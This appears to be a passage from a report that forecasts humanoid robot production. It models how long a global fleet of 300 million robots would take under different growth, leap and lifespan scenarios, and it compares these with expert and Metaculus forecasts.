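China's lead in assembly is the hardest to overcome by 2028. If China's output keeps doubling every nine months, it will be making nearly 10,000 robots a week in late 2028. Tesla would be making about 4,000 a week by then if it reached 1,000 a week at the end of 2027 and doubled its output every six months after that.

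China's lead in deploying humanoids is much less secure than its lead in making them, because so many Chinese robots perform on stage or collect data. China has more experience with factory automation. It installed 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, while the United States installed almost 38,500 in 2025, about 6 per cent of that year's total. If private Chinese factories reorder humanoids without subsidies by 2028, China will probably lead in useful work too. If they don't but American warehouses do, the United States could lead in useful work while still making far fewer robots.

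## How many years a fleet of hundreds of millions would take

Makers will probably build about 60,000 humanoids in 2026, the full-year total in the projection that TechNode reports. Supplying a fleet of 300 million would take 5,000 times that many. If output grows by the same factor every year, the total ever built is

*total = Q₀ × (mⁿ − 1) ÷ (m − 1)*

Here *Q₀* is output in 2026, *m* is the yearly multiplier and *n* is the number of years, counting 2026 as the first. If output doubles every year, makers will have built 246 million robots after 12 years and 491 million after 13, so they pass 300 million in 2038. The few tens of thousands of robots built before 2026 would barely change these totals. The next table gives the year for four growth rates.

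| Yearly growth | From 60,000, no retirements | From 100,000, no retirements | From 60,000, robots last eight years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tripling | 2034 | 2033 | 2034 |
| Doubling | 2038 | 2037 | 2038 |
| 50 per cent | 2045 | 2044 | 2045 |
| 30 per cent | 2053 | 2051 | 2054 |

Starting from 100,000 robots, the Chinese industry ministry's forecast for 2026, brings the doubling case forward by only about nine months.

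Retirements matter even less when growth is fast. If output doubles every year, an eight-year working life delays the 300 millionth working robot by about two days, because the robots that wear out by early 2038 come from years when makers built very few. The delay is about five weeks at 50 per cent growth and six months at 30 per cent. Working life becomes important later, once the fleet stops growing and makers mostly build replacements.

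### Denain and Rivière's judgement for 2030

No industry grows at a constant rate for decades, so a better calculation divides the growth into stages. Denain and Rivière give the most careful estimate for the years to 2030. They assume a leap in robot ability at the end of 2027, when output is about 200,000 humanoids a year. The next table shows the annual production rates they consider possible by the end of 2030.

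| Type of robot | Clearly achievable | Plausible or ambitious | Near or beyond the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Over 15 million |
| Four-legged robots | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

The humanoid figures are lower than the 10 million to 30 million a year derived from wartime production, partly because companies would spend much of 2028 constructing buildings and installing machines. A new Western plant begun in January 2028 would open in 2030 at the earliest.

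Delaying the faster, wartime-based growth by one year would greatly reduce output in 2030. If output followed its old trend in 2028, multiplying by 2.5, and grew at the wartime-based rates only in 2029 and 2030, it would reach about 6 million to 15 million a year. If it didn't grow at all in 2028, it would reach only 2.5 million to 6 million. Together, these ranges cover nearly all the output levels that Denain and Rivière consider achievable or plausible.

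The limited supply of reducers is the other reason for the lower figures. Gear makers' current plans would support only 1.5 million to 3 million robots a year, and making more than 15 million a year would probably require robots with simple hands.

The judgement about factories and gears is sound, but the date of the leap is only an assumption. The end of 2027 is about a year away, and most humanoid projects in factories and warehouses are still trials.

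### Three scenarios

The scenarios below extend the calculation to 300 million robots. They all start from 60,000 robots in 2026 and assume that every robot is sold, starts work in the year it is built and lasts eight years.

| Assumption | Gradual progress | Leap, people build | Leap, robots help build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leap in ability | None | End of 2027 | End of 2027 |
| Output in 2027 | 102,000 | 130,000 | 130,000 |
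| Output in 2028 | 173,000 | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| Output in 2029 | 295,000 | 900,000 | 900,000 |
| Output in 2030 | 500,000 | 3 million | 3 million |
| Yearly growth from 2031 until output passes 10 million | 35 per cent | 100 per cent | 100 per cent |
| Yearly growth after that | 15 per cent | 30 per cent | 100 per cent |

The fleet at the end of each year is the sum of the last eight years' output. It passes each level in the following years:

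| Robots in use | Gradual progress | Leap, people build | Leap, robots help build |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2030 | 2029 | 2029 |
| 10 million | 2036 | 2031 | 2031 |
| 100 million | 2045 | 2036 | 2035 |
| 300 million | 2053 | 2040 | 2036 |

The **gradual progress** scenario assumes that robots improve steadily but never suddenly become able to do most manual jobs. Its output of 500,000 robots in 2030 matches the projection that TechNode reports, and its final growth rate of 15 per cent is slightly below the current growth of electric car sales. Bank of America expects 1.2 million shipments in 2030, which would be faster growth than electric cars had in their early years, according to Fortune (2026). If output started from that figure and the later growth rates stayed the same, the fleet would reach 300 million sooner, in 2049, a year earlier than UBS forecasts.

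The fleet in this scenario could also stop growing well short of 300 million. The scenario requires buyers for 62 million robots in 2053, and there might never be that much demand for robots that improve only slowly.

**Leap, people build.** Output of 3 million robots in 2030 implies a rate of about 5 million a year by December, the bottom of the range that Denain and Rivière call plausible. Makers then double output twice by converting car plants and filling the factories they have already begun building. After that, they need new plants, and new mines to supply the magnets. Todd takes the 30 per cent growth rate from large companies and treats it as a lower bound, but a whole industry with its suppliers is harder to expand than one company.

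In this scenario, makers need about 9 years from the leap to reach 100 million robots and 12 to reach 300 million. This is close to Timothy B. Lee's guess in his debate with Cotra that it will take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype with human abilities to 100 million or a billion affordable, easily repaired robots.

Lee's caution comes partly from watching Starship, a company whose small wheeled robots deliver lunches. When Lee first saw the robots, they seemed ready to spread everywhere. They needed no major hardware breakthrough, but six years later they still weren't everywhere, though the company was far bigger. The comparison has limits, because a humanoid that can do most manual jobs would be worth much more to its owner than a lunch delivery robot, so investors would push much harder for it.

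The **"Leap, robots help build"** scenario follows the same path until output passes 10 million robots a year, because Denain and Rivière expect robots to speed up robot production only after the first few waves. From then on, robots do enough of the work in factories, mines and construction for output to keep doubling every year. Binder calculates roughly that pace for a fully automated economy, and said in an interview with Forethought that the result holds even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation.

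Doubling every year is about 2.6 times as fast as growing by 30 per cent a year. Todd guesses that superintelligent AI could make the expansion 2 to 10 times as fast as past ones, so this scenario is near the low end of that range. If output tripled every year from 2031 instead, the fleet would reach 300 million in 2034.

Even annual doubling seems unlikely to last long. At that rate, makers would build 192 million robots in 2036. With 3 kilograms of magnets in each, those robots would need more than twice the magnet material the world makes today. Robots could dig the mines, but they would not speed up permits or geological surveys, and most of the mining would have to start before 2033, when people would still be doing nearly all of it.

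### Which assumption moves the date most

The next table changes one assumption at a time in the scenario where the leap comes at the end of 2027 and people do the building.

| Change | 300 million in use |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Leap comes at the end of 2032 | 2043 |
| Output grows by 15 per cent a year after passing 10 million | 2044 |
| Output doubles every year after passing 10 million | 2036 |
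| Robots last four years | 2041 |
| Robots last twelve years | 2040 |
| Output rate is 1.5 million a year at the end of 2030 | 2042 |
| Output rate is 15 million a year at the end of 2030 | 2037 |

The date depends most on the growth rate after output reaches 10 million a year, and it moves by eight years between the lowest and highest rates. Every robot in the fleet of 2040 would be built after output passed 10 million a year, so the earlier years affect the date only by determining when that stage begins. Even the tenfold range in Denain and Rivière's estimates for 2030 moves the date by only five years.

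Starting rapid growth in 2032 instead of 2027 delays the fleet by only three years. This assumes that makers follow the gradual path until 2032 and then double output every year until it passes 10 million robots a year. By 2032 they would already be building about 900,000 robots a year, so they would start the faster growth with far more factories and suppliers than in 2027.

Having no leap at all would delay the fleet much more than having a late one. With gradual progress and growth of 30 per cent in the last stage, instead of 15 per cent, the fleet would reach 300 million in 2048, eight years later than with a leap in 2027.

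The robots' working life has little effect on when the fleet reaches hundreds of millions if output grows by 30 per cent a year, but it matters more if growth is slower. If output grew by 15 per cent a year after passing 10 million robots annually, cutting the working life from eight years to four would delay a fleet of 300 million from 2044 to 2047.

Repairs could cause a longer delay than retirements. Lee agrees that manufacturing growth becomes predictable once it starts, but objects that a robot isn't economical if it has to go back to the factory after a week because an elbow motor has worn out. If robots spent half their time waiting for repair, customers would need 600 million to keep 300 million at work. Makers would reach 600 million in 2042.

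The dates also assume that makers expect to sell far more than 300 million robots. In 2040 they would build about 98 million, although 37.5 million a year would be enough to sustain a fleet of 300 million. If the industry stopped expanding at 37.5 million a year, to avoid building factories that it would soon have to close, the fleet would reach 300 million in 2044 instead of 2040. Makers would therefore reach the first 300 million sooner if they were confident that the market would grow to a billion.

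### What forecasters on Metaculus expect

Epoch AI and Metaculus, a website that combines the predictions of many volunteer forecasters, released questions about robot investment, suppliers and abilities that bear on the scenarios' assumptions. In early December 2026, Metaculus showed an 80 per cent chance that before 2031 a state or organisation will launch a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing. If factory space costs as much per square foot as Tesla's Texas expansion and produces 0.09 robots per square foot a year, that sum would pay for enough space to make very roughly 25 million to 50 million robots a year. Makers reach that output in 2035 to 2037 in the scenario where people do the building, though a project can launch long before anyone spends the money.

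The forecasters expect general-purpose robots to be able to build a small house on their own by August 2032. In June 2026, the estimate for Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* was August 2030. These dates fit the scenario in which robots help with the building and start to affect output in 2033. However, a robot that can build one house may still be too slow or expensive to build factories.

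Forecasters also expect Chinese companies to supply about 67 per cent of the world's precision reducers by the end of 2030, so Chinese suppliers would largely determine how quickly output could grow after a leap.

An older Metaculus question, from outside Epoch AI's series, comes closer to a production forecast. *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) asks how many humanoids will be sold for household tasks before 2031, and the estimate in October 2025 was 3.47 million. That is three times as many as makers would build for all purposes by then under gradual progress, and about four fifths of what they would build after a leap in 2027. So these forecasters either expected a leap or greatly overestimated household sales.

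All these estimates come from small groups of 11 to 31 people per question. The household estimate is also more than a year old, and factories, theme parks and laboratories still buy far more humanoids than households do.
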